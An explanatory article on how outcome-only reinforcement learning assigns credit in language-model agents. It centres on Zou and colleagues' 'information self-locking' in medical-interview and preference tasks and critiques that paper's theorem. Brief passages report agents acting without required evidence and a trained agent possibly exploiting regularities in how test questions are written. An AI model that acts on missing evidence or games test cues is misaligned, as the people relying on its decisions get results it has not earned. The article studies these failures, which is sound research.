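# Directional critiques in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

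## How is an agent trained from a reward that comes only at the end?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, it asks a question or calls a software tool, reads the response, and decides what to do next. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Often the only feedback is a single reward at the end of each attempt.

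A directional critique is a label that marks one step as better or worse without measuring the difference. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to shift credit between the steps of an attempt while leaving the final reward unchanged. The method, called AREW (advantage reweighting), is designed to counter what the paper calls information self-locking, in which agents stop seeking useful information and stop using what they get. Both the failure and the remedy depend on how training converts one final reward into changes at individual steps.

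### An agent that questions a patient

In the MediQ task, for example, the agent reads a short description of a patient and a medical question with four candidate answers. It can then ask the patient one simple question per turn, for up to eight turns, before choosing a diagnosis. A second language model plays the patient and either gives information or replies that it cannot answer. The agent earns 1 if the final diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong, and nothing it does earlier directly changes the score.

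An episode is one such run, from the description to the diagnosis (papers also use "trajectory" or "rollout"). A turn is one question and its reply, and the reply is the agent's observation. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose what to do next. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, with weights $\theta$. Given all the text so far, $h_t$, the model computes a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ for any next question $a_t$. A question consists of many tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one by one, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

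The agent sees only replies. It never sees the patient's actual condition, the one fact that decides its score. This is called partial observability, and the standard mathematical model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a hidden state, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, a rule for what the agent observes after each action, and a reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to distinguish the training of agents from the older practice of tuning a chatbot to human preferences, in which an episode consists of one prompt and one response.

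### The outcome reward

An outcome reward is given once, at the end, for the final result. It suits tasks where a program can check the answer. For those tasks it takes few resources and scales well, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it doesn't identify which step caused the success or failure. The main alternative, imitation, needs complete worked examples. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is rarely practical for human annotators to write these examples for a task like a research report, which takes rounds of searching and reasoning before the first draft.

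Outcome rewards are common in published work but not universal. Of the 32 training methods for coding agents that Zhang and colleagues list, seventeen use outcome rewards and fifteen use some kind of process feedback. Among the nine methods for automated software engineering, seven use outcome rewards and two use process feedback. A later survey by Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, covers papers up to the end of July 2026 and still describes the reward in agent training as sparse and terminal. Two papers from October 2026, *My FAULT* (2026) and *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), start from the same premise. This evidence covers only published research, and companies disclose little about how they train commercial coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

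### From a result to an update

The rule that turns rewards into learning is the policy gradient. In words: for every decision in an episode, find the change to the weights that would make that decision more probable, scale the change by how much better than usual the decision turned out, and add up all the scaled changes. As a formula,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

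Here $J$ is the average reward the policy earns, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over episodes the current policy produces. The gradient of the log-probability gives a direction in the space of weights, and the advantage $A_t$ determines the sign and size of the step. A positive advantage makes the agent more likely to ask the same question in the same situation, and a negative advantage makes it less likely.

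REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this family, in its simplest form uses the raw final reward in place of $A_t$. This works, but inefficiently. If an agent that diagnoses patients receives a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, it learns nothing from a wrong diagnosis, because the reward multiplies the gradient by zero. A correct diagnosis also counts as much in a trivial case as in a hard one. Subtracting a baseline, such as the agent's average reward on similar patients, fixes both problems. If the agent diagnoses 60% of such patients correctly, a correct diagnosis counts as +0.4 and a wrong one as −0.6. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible decisions must sum to one, which makes the terms added by the baseline cancel out on average.

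The advantage is defined as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. $V(s)$ is the expected final reward from situation $s$ under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final reward from the same situation after the agent makes decision $a$. Nobody knows either value for a language model halfway through an interview, so every algorithm has to estimate the difference.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a critic, or value model, which is a second network that learns to forecast the final reward from any point in an episode. The critic is typically as large as the policy. PPO compares what happened with the critic's forecast to estimate how much better or worse each decision was than expected. It also limits how far one round of training can move the policy. To do this, it divides a decision's probability under the new weights by its probability under the weights that produced the episode.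 Once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the direction the update favours (past 1.2 or 0.8 in the experiments of Zou and colleagues), the decision stops contributing to the update.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does away with the critic. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ is set against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

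If an agent interviews the same patient four times and gets the diagnosis right twice, the rewards (1 for right, 0 for wrong) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing about the task from that group. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant, computes and clips the probability ratio for a whole response instead of token by token, but it still gives each response a single advantage.

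### Five questions and one reward

Suppose the agent asks five questions and then gives the right diagnosis. The second and fourth questions reveal facts that narrow the possible diagnoses. The other three either repeat earlier questions or get the reply "I cannot answer". Suppose also that the critic's forecasts are perfect, so they rise after the two useful replies and don't change after the others.

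| Question | Useful? | Critic's forecast just before it | PPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 5 | no | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |

GRPO reinforces all five alike. In a failed interview it would discourage all five alike, including any that a good doctor would have asked.

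The PPO column may be more surprising, since a critic might be expected to tell the questions apart. Question 1 was useless and question 2 was useful, yet both get an advantage of 0.60. PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the changes in the critic's forecast from the current step to the end, with two parameters that discount the later changes. Zou and colleagues set both parameters to 1, so nothing is discounted and the intermediate forecasts cancel. The advantage is then the final reward minus the forecast just before the decision.

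With the opposite setting, each question would earn only the change in forecast that immediately followed it: 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0. These credits are correct because the example assumes a perfect critic. Zhang describes an accurate value function for a language model as notoriously difficult to train. Errors in the forecasts would cause errors in the credit.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in an episode deserve credit or blame for the result. The errors of an outcome reward tend to average out over many episodes. A pointless question leads to fewer successes than a useful one asked in its place, provided the agent uses the reply, so the update comes to favour the useful one. It is unclear how many episodes this takes. For an episode of 100 turns with a right-or-wrong reward, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred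 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang adds that this multiplier doesn't hold in general, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how decisions vary together, so the hundredfold figure is at best a rule of thumb.

Eight turns is short by current standards. Agents that repair software on the SWE-bench benchmark take from 20 to more than 100 turns, and in one experiment that Zhang cites they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run failed, a bad tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sound steps after it would all receive the same penalty. Zhang counts 56 methods since January 2024 whose main contribution is a new way to assign credit in language-model training, which suggests the problem is hard.

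Partial observability adds a problem that longer training may not fix. An agent may ask a patient a sensible question that the patient cannot answer, and in hindsight the question resembles a careless one. Zhang wants credit-assignment methods to distinguish bad decisions from information gaps that no available action could have closed, and both of these from exploratory steps that were right to take even though they produced no immediate benefit. Most current methods do not make these distinctions. Of 42 methods that Zhang audited in full text, ten explicitly address partial observability.

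### Choosing questions and using answers

Zou and colleagues use the term active reasoning for tasks in which the agent starts with too little information and must get the rest by asking or acting. The medical interviews are one example, whereas a mathematics problem normally puts everything the solver needs into the prompt. Zou and colleagues also study agents that infer a user's taste in films from comparisons, diagnose faulty devices, and handle telecom customer service.

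In all of these the agent has two jobs. Action selection is the choice of the next question, tool call or other act, and it decides what evidence the agent will see. Belief tracking is the updating of the agent's view of the task once the evidence is in. Write $b_t$ for the agent's view at turn $t$, $o_t$ for the reply, $s^\star$ for the patient's true condition and $H$ for the number of turns. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is then

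$$p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(b_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi^{\text{as}}_\theta(a_t \mid b_t)\; O(o_t \mid s^\star, a_t)\; \pi^{\text{bt}}_\theta(b_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The terms follow the order of events:

- $p_\theta(b_0)$ is the probability of the view the agent forms from the written description, before it has asked anything.
- $\pi^{\text{as}}_\theta(a_t \mid b_t)$ is action selection: the probability of asking question $a_t$ on the present view.
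- $O(o_t \mid s^\star, a_t)$ is the probability of the patient's reply, which depends on the true condition and on the question.
- $\pi^{\text{bt}}_\theta(b_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t, o_t)$ is belief tracking: the probability of the revised view, from the old view, the question and the reply.

The patient's term is the only one without the subscript $\theta$, because training changes the agent but not the patient. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the patient's term drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the agent's weights. The policy gradient is then a sum over the questions plus a sum over the belief updates, and both use the same final reward.

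The belief $b_t$ is a tool for analysis. A language model need not keep a separate table with a probability for each diagnosis, and the same weights do both jobs. Experimenters instead observe a belief readout. After each reply, the agent is prompted to score each of the four candidate answers between 0 and 1, with every score starting at 0.5. The agent can change each score independently, so the four need not add up to 1 as probabilities would.

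Because a single reward covers both asking questions and updating scores, it can penalize a good question for a mistake in the scoring. Suppose the agent asks which medicines the patient takes and learns that the patient has been on isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, for six months. The question was good, and the reply bears on the diagnosis. But the agent leaves its four scores unchanged and picks the wrong answer. The episode earns 0, the advantage is negative, and the update makes the agent less likely to ask about medicines next time.

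## What is the evidence that agents stop gathering and using information?

If outcome-only training often penalised good questions in this way, agents could earn more reward without learning to ask better ones. Zou and colleagues looked for this pattern in two tasks where they could score questions and belief updates separately. In both tasks, the prompt makes the agent alternate between asking a question and restating its belief, so it never stops asking. The failure would show up as questions that bring in no new information, and as beliefs that don't move towards the truth when a reply does contain new information.

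### Scoring the questions and the updates

In the preference-estimation task, the agent sees a list of films, each scored on several attributes, and must estimate how much a simulated user cares about each attribute. These hidden weights, written $\mathbf{w}^\star$, lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts by guessing 0.5 for every weight. It then picks two films and asks whether the user prefers the first. A fixed rule determines the reply, which is yes, no or equal, and the agent revises its guess.

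The task has two variants. In the gated variant, PE-G, the agent also chooses two or three attributes, and the user compares the films on those alone. In the full variant, PE-F, the user always compares the films on all the attributes (six or eight). PE-G gives a reward of 1 if the final guess's cosine similarity to the user's true weights is more than 0.03 higher than the starting guess's. (Cosine similarity measures how well two lists of numbers match in their proportions, and 1 is a perfect match.) PE-F gives more reward the more the guess improves.

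Some comparisons in PE-G are useless. Suppose the agent chooses the attributes action and humour. Film A scores 8 for action and 3 for humour, and film B scores 4 and 7. If the user adds up the scores after multiplying each by its weight, they prefer A exactly when they care more about action than about humour, so the reply is informative. If A instead scored 8 and 7 and B scored 4 and 3, A would win whatever the weights, and the reply would add nothing. The action-selection score $\text{AS}_t$ is 1 when each film beats the other on at least one chosen attribute, and 0 otherwise. The belief-tracking score is the improvement in the guess after the reply:

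$$\text{BT}_t = \text{sim}(\mathbf{w}_{t+1}, \mathbf{w}^\star) - \text{sim}(\mathbf{w}_t, \mathbf{w}^\star).$$

For example, if the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, moving the guess from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.4) raises the similarity from 0.78 to 0.92, which gives a score of 0.14.

For MediQ, the medical interview task, Zou and colleagues score a question by the number of new clinical facts in the patient's reply. They score the update by the change in the margin between the correct answer and the highest-rated wrong answer. If all four answers start at 0.5, and the agent moves the correct one to 0.7 and a wrong one to 0.6, the margin rises from 0 to 0.1.

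The MediQ question score counts every new fact equally, whether or not it bears on the diagnosis, so an agent that learned to ask only about the decisive symptoms could score worse while becoming a better diagnostician. This problem affects PE-G less because an agent can never learn anything from a comparison in which one film wins on every chosen attribute.

### More reward without better questions

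Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, using PPO with only the outcome reward. Its success rate on PE-G with two attributes rose from 15% to 24%, and its accuracy on MediQ rose from 39% to 50.5%. During training on these tasks, the action-selection score did not improve and sometimes fell, while the belief-tracking score rose only slightly.

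The trained agent's questions were poor in absolute terms too. On PE-G with three attributes, its action-selection score averaged 0.049 on the test set, so it could learn something from only about one comparison in twenty. The prompt explicitly tells the agent to avoid comparisons in which one film wins on every chosen attribute. To check their measure, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the same behaviour against a rubric, which gave a higher but still low score of 0.177. In MediQ, the trained agent got 0.222 new facts per question, or fewer than two in an eight-question interview.

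A score that stays flat during training shows that the agent failed to learn to ask good questions. Only the falling scores support the stronger claim that it stopped asking them. The extent of the problem seems to depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open-weight model, gained far more from the same kind of training on MediQ, rising from 35.25% to 63.5%, but fell from 12.33% to 11% on PE-G with three attributes.

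Zou and colleagues then tested whether poor belief tracking hides the value of good questions. They held the questions and replies fixed and compared the agent's own belief updates with those of a stronger updater, either a hand-written rule or a frontier language model. The action-selection score correlated much more closely with reward under the stronger updater. The difference must come from how each updater used the same questions and replies.

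A frontier model also has more medical knowledge than a 7-billion-parameter model, but that alone would not explain the result. If a model could diagnose every patient from the opening description, it would earn the reward whatever the questions were, which would weaken the correlation. More likely, the agent failed to use much of the information its better questions uncovered. Good questions would then have earned it little more reward than bad ones, so training would have favoured them only weakly.

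### Replacing every reply with "Unknown"

Zou and colleagues measured how much the agent relies on what the patient tells it by replacing every reply in MediQ with "Unknown" and leaving everything else unchanged. They did this before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Accuracy with real replies | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Drop | Belief consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 | 78.7 |
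| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 | 92.8 |

Without the replies, the trained agent's accuracy fell by about half as much. Zou and colleagues conclude that evidence from the interview has less effect on the agent's final decision. They interpret the rise in belief consistency as stubbornness, with the agent increasingly keeping to its initial judgement.

The smaller drop could also mean that the agent became better at inferring the diagnosis from the opening description, rather than that it ignores replies. The accuracies fit this explanation well. Training raised accuracy by 25 points when every reply was replaced by "Unknown" and by 19.75 points with real replies, so the whole gain could have come from answering better without the interview. Without replies, the untrained agent barely beat the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, while the trained agent was right more than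 half the time. It may have learned to read the description more carefully, or it may have learned regularities in how the test's questions are written, which would be useless with real patients. The higher belief consistency also fits, since an agent whose first judgement is more often right has less reason to change it.

The trained agent may also be able to use good replies but seldom get any. If its questions yield fewer than two new facts per interview, replacing the replies removes little information. The "Unknown" test therefore can't distinguish an agent that asks uninformative questions from one that ignores the answers. A better test would give the trained agent replies that should change the diagnosis and check whether its scores change.

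The size of the effect is uncertain too. The accuracies come in steps of 0.25 points, which suggests a test set of 400 cases. If the four accuracies came from independent samples of that size, the 5.25-point difference between the two drops would have a standard error of almost 5 points. Testing all the agents on the same cases would make the comparison more precise, though how much depends on how often individual answers changed. Even so, the halving of the drop is suggestive at best. But the 25-point rise in accuracy without replies is far too large to be noise.

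The trained score of 61.00 also differs from the paper's main table, which gives 50.50 for Qwen trained with PPO and the outcome reward on MediQ. Chance could explain the difference between the scores before training, 39.00 and 41.25, but the 10.5-point gap after training is about three standard errors on 400 cases. The "Unknown" test may have used a different training algorithm, since Zou and colleagues also trained Qwen with GRPO and GSPO, or a different checkpoint from the same run. It may have used Llama, whose trained score of 63.50 is close to 61.00, although Llama's untrained score of 35.25 fits less well. The closest score in the main table is 61.25, for Qwen trained with AREW, but the paper describes the test as using outcome-only training, so this would have to be a labelling mistake. None of these explanations is clearly right. The comparison is informative only if the two agents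 started from the same model and differ only in outcome-only training.

### Search agents that skip or repeat searches

The closest match from another group comes from agents that answer factual questions with a search engine. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They rewarded only final answers that exactly matched a reference answer, as in the earlier search agent Search-R1. They then counted three kinds of deficient search behaviour on seven question-answering benchmarks: answering without searching, repeating a query, and issuing a malformed or empty query.

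The 3-billion-parameter agent did at least one of these in 23.36% of its episodes. The retrieved passages contained the correct answer in 43.23% of those episodes and 64.48% of the others. The gap was wider for the larger agent, at 37.43% against 67.92%. The paper also reports that the smaller agent's accuracy was 19.78% in those episodes and 52.04% in the others, but these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 44.5%, while the paper elsewhere reports 36% for the same agent. The retrieval figures match the overall rate and are safer to rely on.

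Hard questions may lead to both bad searching and wrong answers, so these comparisons don't prove that the first caused the second. They also don't show that training made the searching worse, because they don't include the untrained versions of the agents. Deficient searches accounted for 33.3% of the smaller agent's retrieval failures and 19.58% of the larger one's. In the rest, the agents issued valid, distinct queries that still missed the answer.

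A training experiment by Wang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They first rewarded the smaller model only for retrieving passages that contained the answer, then switched to the usual reward for a correct final answer. After the first stage, the rate of deficient searching was 14.60%, compared with 23.36% for the agent trained on final answers throughout. After the second stage it fell to 6.96%, and the share of questions for which the agent retrieved the answer rose from 62.55% to 64.50%. Training on final answers alone had therefore not made the agent search as well as it could, but the same reward more than halved deficient searching in an agent that had first been trained to retrieve answers. This fits the idea of self-locking, in which an agent's starting ability determines whether it can learn to gather information from the final reward.

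The experiment also gives some evidence about how agents use information. The agent trained on final answers throughout found passages containing the answer for 59.5% of questions but answered only 36% correctly. The other figures imply a higher accuracy, but even that would leave a 15-point gap. Part of the gap may come from the strict scoring, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The study does not separately measure belief tracking, so its evidence is stronger for poor action selection than for the full two-way failure that Zou and colleagues describe.

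### Agents that act without the evidence

More recent agents also act on incomplete information. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, on 43 cases in which the decision to act depended on one record. When the experimenters made that record unavailable, the rate at which the agents acted fell by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of episodes. In 22 of the cases, the experimenters instead changed a field so that it violated a condition for acting, and the rate fell by 54.5 to 70 points.

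The agents responded to evidence but often acted without it. In 65 of the 66 episodes in which an agent acted without the record, it also called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily before acting. The design is close to the "Unknown" test in MediQ but, unlike that test, doesn't compare agents before and after reinforcement learning. The results therefore show a similar weakness in the use of evidence but leave open whether outcome rewards caused it.

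Another experiment found agents that asked too much. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) replaced some search results with simulated failures and tested agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents recognised that the results were useless, but most kept querying, even when given a rule for when to stop. Search-R1, which was trained with an outcome reward, had not learned to stop either. These agents judged the evidence correctly but did not act on that judgement, unlike self-locked agents, which fail to update their judgement. Belief readouts may therefore mislead, because the confidence an agent states after a reply may not determine its next question.

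Outcome rewards can also increase the number of tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) examined models trained on mathematics problems with a reward only for the correct answer. The paper estimated the largest number of calls that correct solutions needed, and the trained models consistently exceeded it. Tool overuse and self-locking can occur together, because an agent can make many calls and learn little from them. Counting questions or tool calls is therefore a poor test for self-locking.

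*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that when a superficial cue in the prompt often went with a particular kind of task during training, agents learned to choose tools based on the cue instead of what the task required. The effect largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. Because this shortcut comes from a misleading pattern in the training data, it can arise even in an agent that makes good use of the replies it gets.

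### Training that collapses into repetition

Agents can also get worse in ways that have little to do with missing information. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: a choice between two uncertain payoffs, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across a slippery frozen lake, and online shopping. On the first two tasks, performance improved early in training and then collapsed. In the payoff task, the agents at first reasoned about the options in varied ways, but later repeated almost the same text every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. The shopping agents improved without collapsing.

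Warning signs appeared before the reward fell. On the frozen lake with PPO, the spread of rewards between attempts dropped sharply at about step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. This fall in reward distinguishes the Echo Trap from self-locking, in which the reward can keep rising and the developer has no warning. Another difference is that the agent in Sokoban can see the whole board, so it has no hidden facts to ask about.

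*EvoTrainer* (2026), a later study of coding agents, describes a training run for a 4-billion-parameter model in which the validation score rose from 29.71% to 33.28%. Over the same run, the average number of turns roughly doubled, from about 36 to 76, and the number of degenerate episodes rose from 23 to 194. An episode counted as degenerate if, for example, the agent took more than 60 turns and still failed, or gave up within three turns without editing any code. As in the experiments of Zou and colleagues, the score gave no sign that the agent's behaviour was getting worse. But the run had no measure of what the agent learned from each turn, so we can't tell whether self-locking was the cause.

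Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied a failure closer to poor belief tracking. They found that an agent's reasoning can vary between attempts yet hardly depend on the problem, a condition they call template collapse. To detect it, they calculate which prompt in a training batch would be most likely to produce a given passage of reasoning. If the reasoning responds to the problem, this is usually the true prompt. If the collapse is complete, the method identifies the true prompt no more often than chance, which is 1.56% with 64 prompts. A related measure of how strongly the reasoning depends on the prompt had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance. Entropy, the usual measure of how varied the reasoning is, had a slightly negative correlation, between −0.11 and −0.14.

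Template collapse and self-locking both make an agent less responsive to its input, but one can occur without the other. For example, an agent that used each patient's opening description but ignored every later reply would probably pass the test for template collapse, because its reasoning would still differ from patient to patient.

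## Why would the final reward fail to correct this?

A final reward can teach an agent to ask better questions only if those questions lead to more correct diagnoses, which requires the agent to use the replies. But the agent can learn to use replies only if its questions bring in something useful. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, in a study of agents that explore a new environment in one episode and carry out tasks there in later ones. In the paper's example, a robot chef has no incentive to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it has found them.

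Zou and colleagues formalize this argument for active reasoning. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on how much one training update can improve an agent that is poor at both asking questions and using the answers.

### Measuring the two abilities

The theory treats the agent as if it held a probability for every possible answer. Belief quality is the probability that a belief $b$ gives to the true answer, $\Psi(b) = b(s^\star)$. An agent that considers four diagnoses equally likely has a belief quality of 0.25.

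Action-selection informativeness is the average gain in belief quality that an ideal updater would make from the agent's questions over an episode:

$$I_{\text{AS}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(\bar b_H) - \Psi(\bar b_0)\big].$$

The bars mark the beliefs of the ideal updater, which follows Bayes' rule. The theory assumes that the same question to the same patient always gets the same reply. The ideal updater therefore rules out every diagnosis that the reply contradicts and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Repeating a question does not change its beliefs. If the agent's questions rule out two of four equally likely diagnoses, belief quality rises from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.25.

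The ideal updater's beliefs also influence which question the agent asks next. $I_{\text{AS}}$ therefore measures the questions the agent would ask if it had understood every earlier reply, and these may be better than the ones it actually asks.

Belief-tracking capability uses the agent's own beliefs. It is the expected sum of their upward moves:

$$C_{\text{BT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \max\big(\Psi(b_{t+1}) - \Psi(b_t),\, 0\big)\Big].$$

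If the agent's belief quality rises from 0.25 to 0.30, falls to 0.27, and then rises to 0.31, the increases add up to 0.09, and the fall of 0.03 doesn't count.

The self-locking regime is the set of model weights for which both indices are low, with $I_{\text{AS}}$ at most a threshold $\delta$ and $C_{\text{BT}}$ at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The question and update scores in the experiments are rough proxies for these indices.

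### How one weakness hides the value of the other

If an agent ignores every reply, its final diagnosis doesn't depend on what it asked, so every question has the same expected reward and an advantage of zero. A good question gets credit when the interview succeeds and blame when it fails, but interviews that include it succeed no more often than those that don't, so the credit and blame cancel out on average.

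Zou and colleagues extend this to agents that absorb a little of what they hear:

1. They assume that a reply lowers belief quality by the same amount on average, whichever question the agent asked. Two questions can then differ only in how much their replies raise belief quality. They also assume that the average rise in any one turn is at most a fixed multiple of $C_{\text{BT}}$.
2. They assume that a difference in belief quality after one turn can grow by at most a fixed factor before the end of the interview.
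3. They assume that the expected reward depends only on the final belief quality, and that a small change in belief quality can't change the reward by more than a fixed multiple of that change.

Together these imply that the advantage of a question is at most a constant times $C_{\text{BT}}$. If the constant is 1 and $C_{\text{BT}}$ is 0.01, no question can change the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than one percentage point compared with the agent's average question. If one question led to success in 50% of interviews and another in 51%, it would take about 20,000 interviews with each for the difference to reach two standard errors. This sampling noise makes learning harder still, and the theorem leaves it out because it concerns only the average update.

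Poor questions limit belief tracking in a similar way, because an agent that always hears "I cannot answer" gets no practice at using informative replies. With a little useful evidence, it can learn a little. In the theory, the advantage of a belief update is at most a constant times $C_{\text{BT}}$ plus another constant times $I_{\text{AS}}$. The $C_{\text{BT}}$ term covers the case where an agent learns to make better use of the same evidence.

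### How slowly can the agent improve?

A training update with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient. Zou and colleagues multiply the limits on the advantages by limits on how strongly the weights affect the agent's decisions and the two indices. The result, their Theorem 3.4, is a drift inequality with one line for each index:

$$\begin{aligned} \Delta^+ I_{\text{AS}} &\le \eta\,(0\cdot I_{\text{AS}} + \alpha\, C_{\text{BT}}) + o(\eta), \\ \Delta^+ C_{\text{BT}} &\le \eta\,(\beta_I\, I_{\text{AS}} + \beta_C\, C_{\text{BT}}) + o(\eta). \end{aligned}$$

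$\Delta^+$ is the increase in an index after one update, or zero if the index falls. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ depend on the task and the model. The remainder $o(\eta)$ becomes negligible compared with the learning rate $\eta$ as $\eta$ shrinks. The zero in the first line means that asking slightly better questions doesn't directly help the agent learn to ask better ones, so any such gain must come through belief tracking.

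Suppose all three constants are 1, the learning rate is 0.01, $I_{\text{AS}}$ is 0.02 and $C_{\text{BT}}$ is 0.01. If we ignore the remainder, one update can raise informativeness by at most $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ and belief-tracking capability by at most $0.01 \times (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.0003$.

Repeating the calculation gives a minimum time to leave the self-locking regime. Write $m$ for the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta_I + \beta_C$. Without the remainder terms, the agent must stay in the regime for at least

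$$K = \frac{1}{\eta m}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{I_{\text{AS}}(\theta_0)}$$

updates, rounded down, where $\theta_0$ stands for the initial weights. In the example, $m$ is 2. If both thresholds are 0.1, $K$ is $50 \times \ln 5$, or about 80 updates.

This formula is slightly loose. Applying the inequality update by update, with the largest permitted gain each time, gives these upper limits:

| Updates | Informativeness | Belief-tracking capability |
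|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0103 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| 116 | 0.069 | 0.101 |

Belief-tracking capability can pass 0.1 at update 116 at the earliest. Passing 0.1 is enough to leave the regime, which requires both indices to be low.

### Slow improvement is not a permanent trap

The limits in the table grow exponentially because each gain raises the limit on the next one. An agent that gets slightly better at using replies has slightly more to gain from good questions, and better questions give it more evidence to practise on. The inequality therefore permits a slow start followed by rapid improvement, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement because it sets only an upper limit on gains. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the indices may fall or oscillate. They describe self-locking as the lack of a strong upward signal, which is a weaker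 claim than saying the agent is permanently trapped.

Elsewhere they write that an agent in the regime is unlikely to recover without intervention, but the theorem alone doesn't support this. Their PPO runs lasted 200 training steps, and the agent in the example could escape well before then. With their actual learning rate of one millionth, the formula would give about 800,000 updates. Neither figure is a forecast, because the formula's constants are unknown. For a model with billions of weights, the constants could be very large, which would make the minimum escape time very short.

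The theorem also doesn't imply Zou and colleagues' suggestion that belief tracking improves early and then levels off. Even if informativeness stayed fixed at 0.02, the term $\beta_C C_{\text{BT}}$ would let belief-tracking capability grow exponentially. A plateau would require a further limit that isn't in the inequality.

The definition of belief-tracking capability also has a problem. Suppose an agent's belief quality rises by 0.05 and falls by 0.05 in alternate turns, whatever the patient says. Over eight turns its upward moves add up to 0.20, although it has learned nothing. With a threshold of 0.1, this agent is outside the self-locking regime, but it has no more reason to ask good questions than an agent whose beliefs never move.

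### Gaps in the proofs

The proof about questions replaces the average reward after a question with the reward at the average final belief. The two are equal in general only if the reward increases linearly with belief quality. Suppose one question always leads to a final belief quality of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 equally often, so both average 0.5. If the chance of a correct diagnosis is the square of belief quality, the diagnosis is correct 25% of the time after the first question and 50% after the second.

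The reward is unlikely to be linear in practice. An agent that must choose one diagnosis usually goes from wrong to right when it starts to rate the true answer as more likely than the closest rival, so a small change in belief can change the reward a lot. The proof would hold if the whole distribution of downward moves, not just its average, were the same for every question, and if a small difference in belief quality at any turn made only a small difference to the expected reward.

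The proof about belief updates assumes that the agent's future upward moves can't add up to more than the ideal updater would gain from the remaining evidence. Zou and colleagues listed a similar limit among their assumptions in a March 2026 preprint, but the later version introduces it partway through the proof. The agent with alternating beliefs violates this limit because its upward moves need no evidence. So does an agent that thinks longer about the original description and becomes more confident in the right answer.

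The same proof treats the agent's initial belief quality as a baseline that cancels out. This fails if the agent can become less confident in the truth than it was at the start. Suppose an agent starts with a belief quality of 0.25, asks one useless question, and is then equally likely to keep that quality or drop to 0. Both indices are zero, so under the theory either update has zero advantage. But if the chance of success equals belief quality, keeping the belief has an advantage of +0.125 and dropping it has one of −0.125. Training on the reward could therefore teach the agent to avoid the harmful update. Avoiding it wouldn't by itself raise either index, so the drift inequality might still hold, but it would need a different proof.

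The escape-time formula also requires the informativeness threshold $\delta$ to be at least $\varepsilon$ and initial belief-tracking capability to be no greater than initial informativeness. If the agent in the example started with an informativeness of 0.001 and a capability of 0.09, the formula would give 230 updates, while the inequality would permit escape after 11. Using the larger starting value in the formula fixes this.

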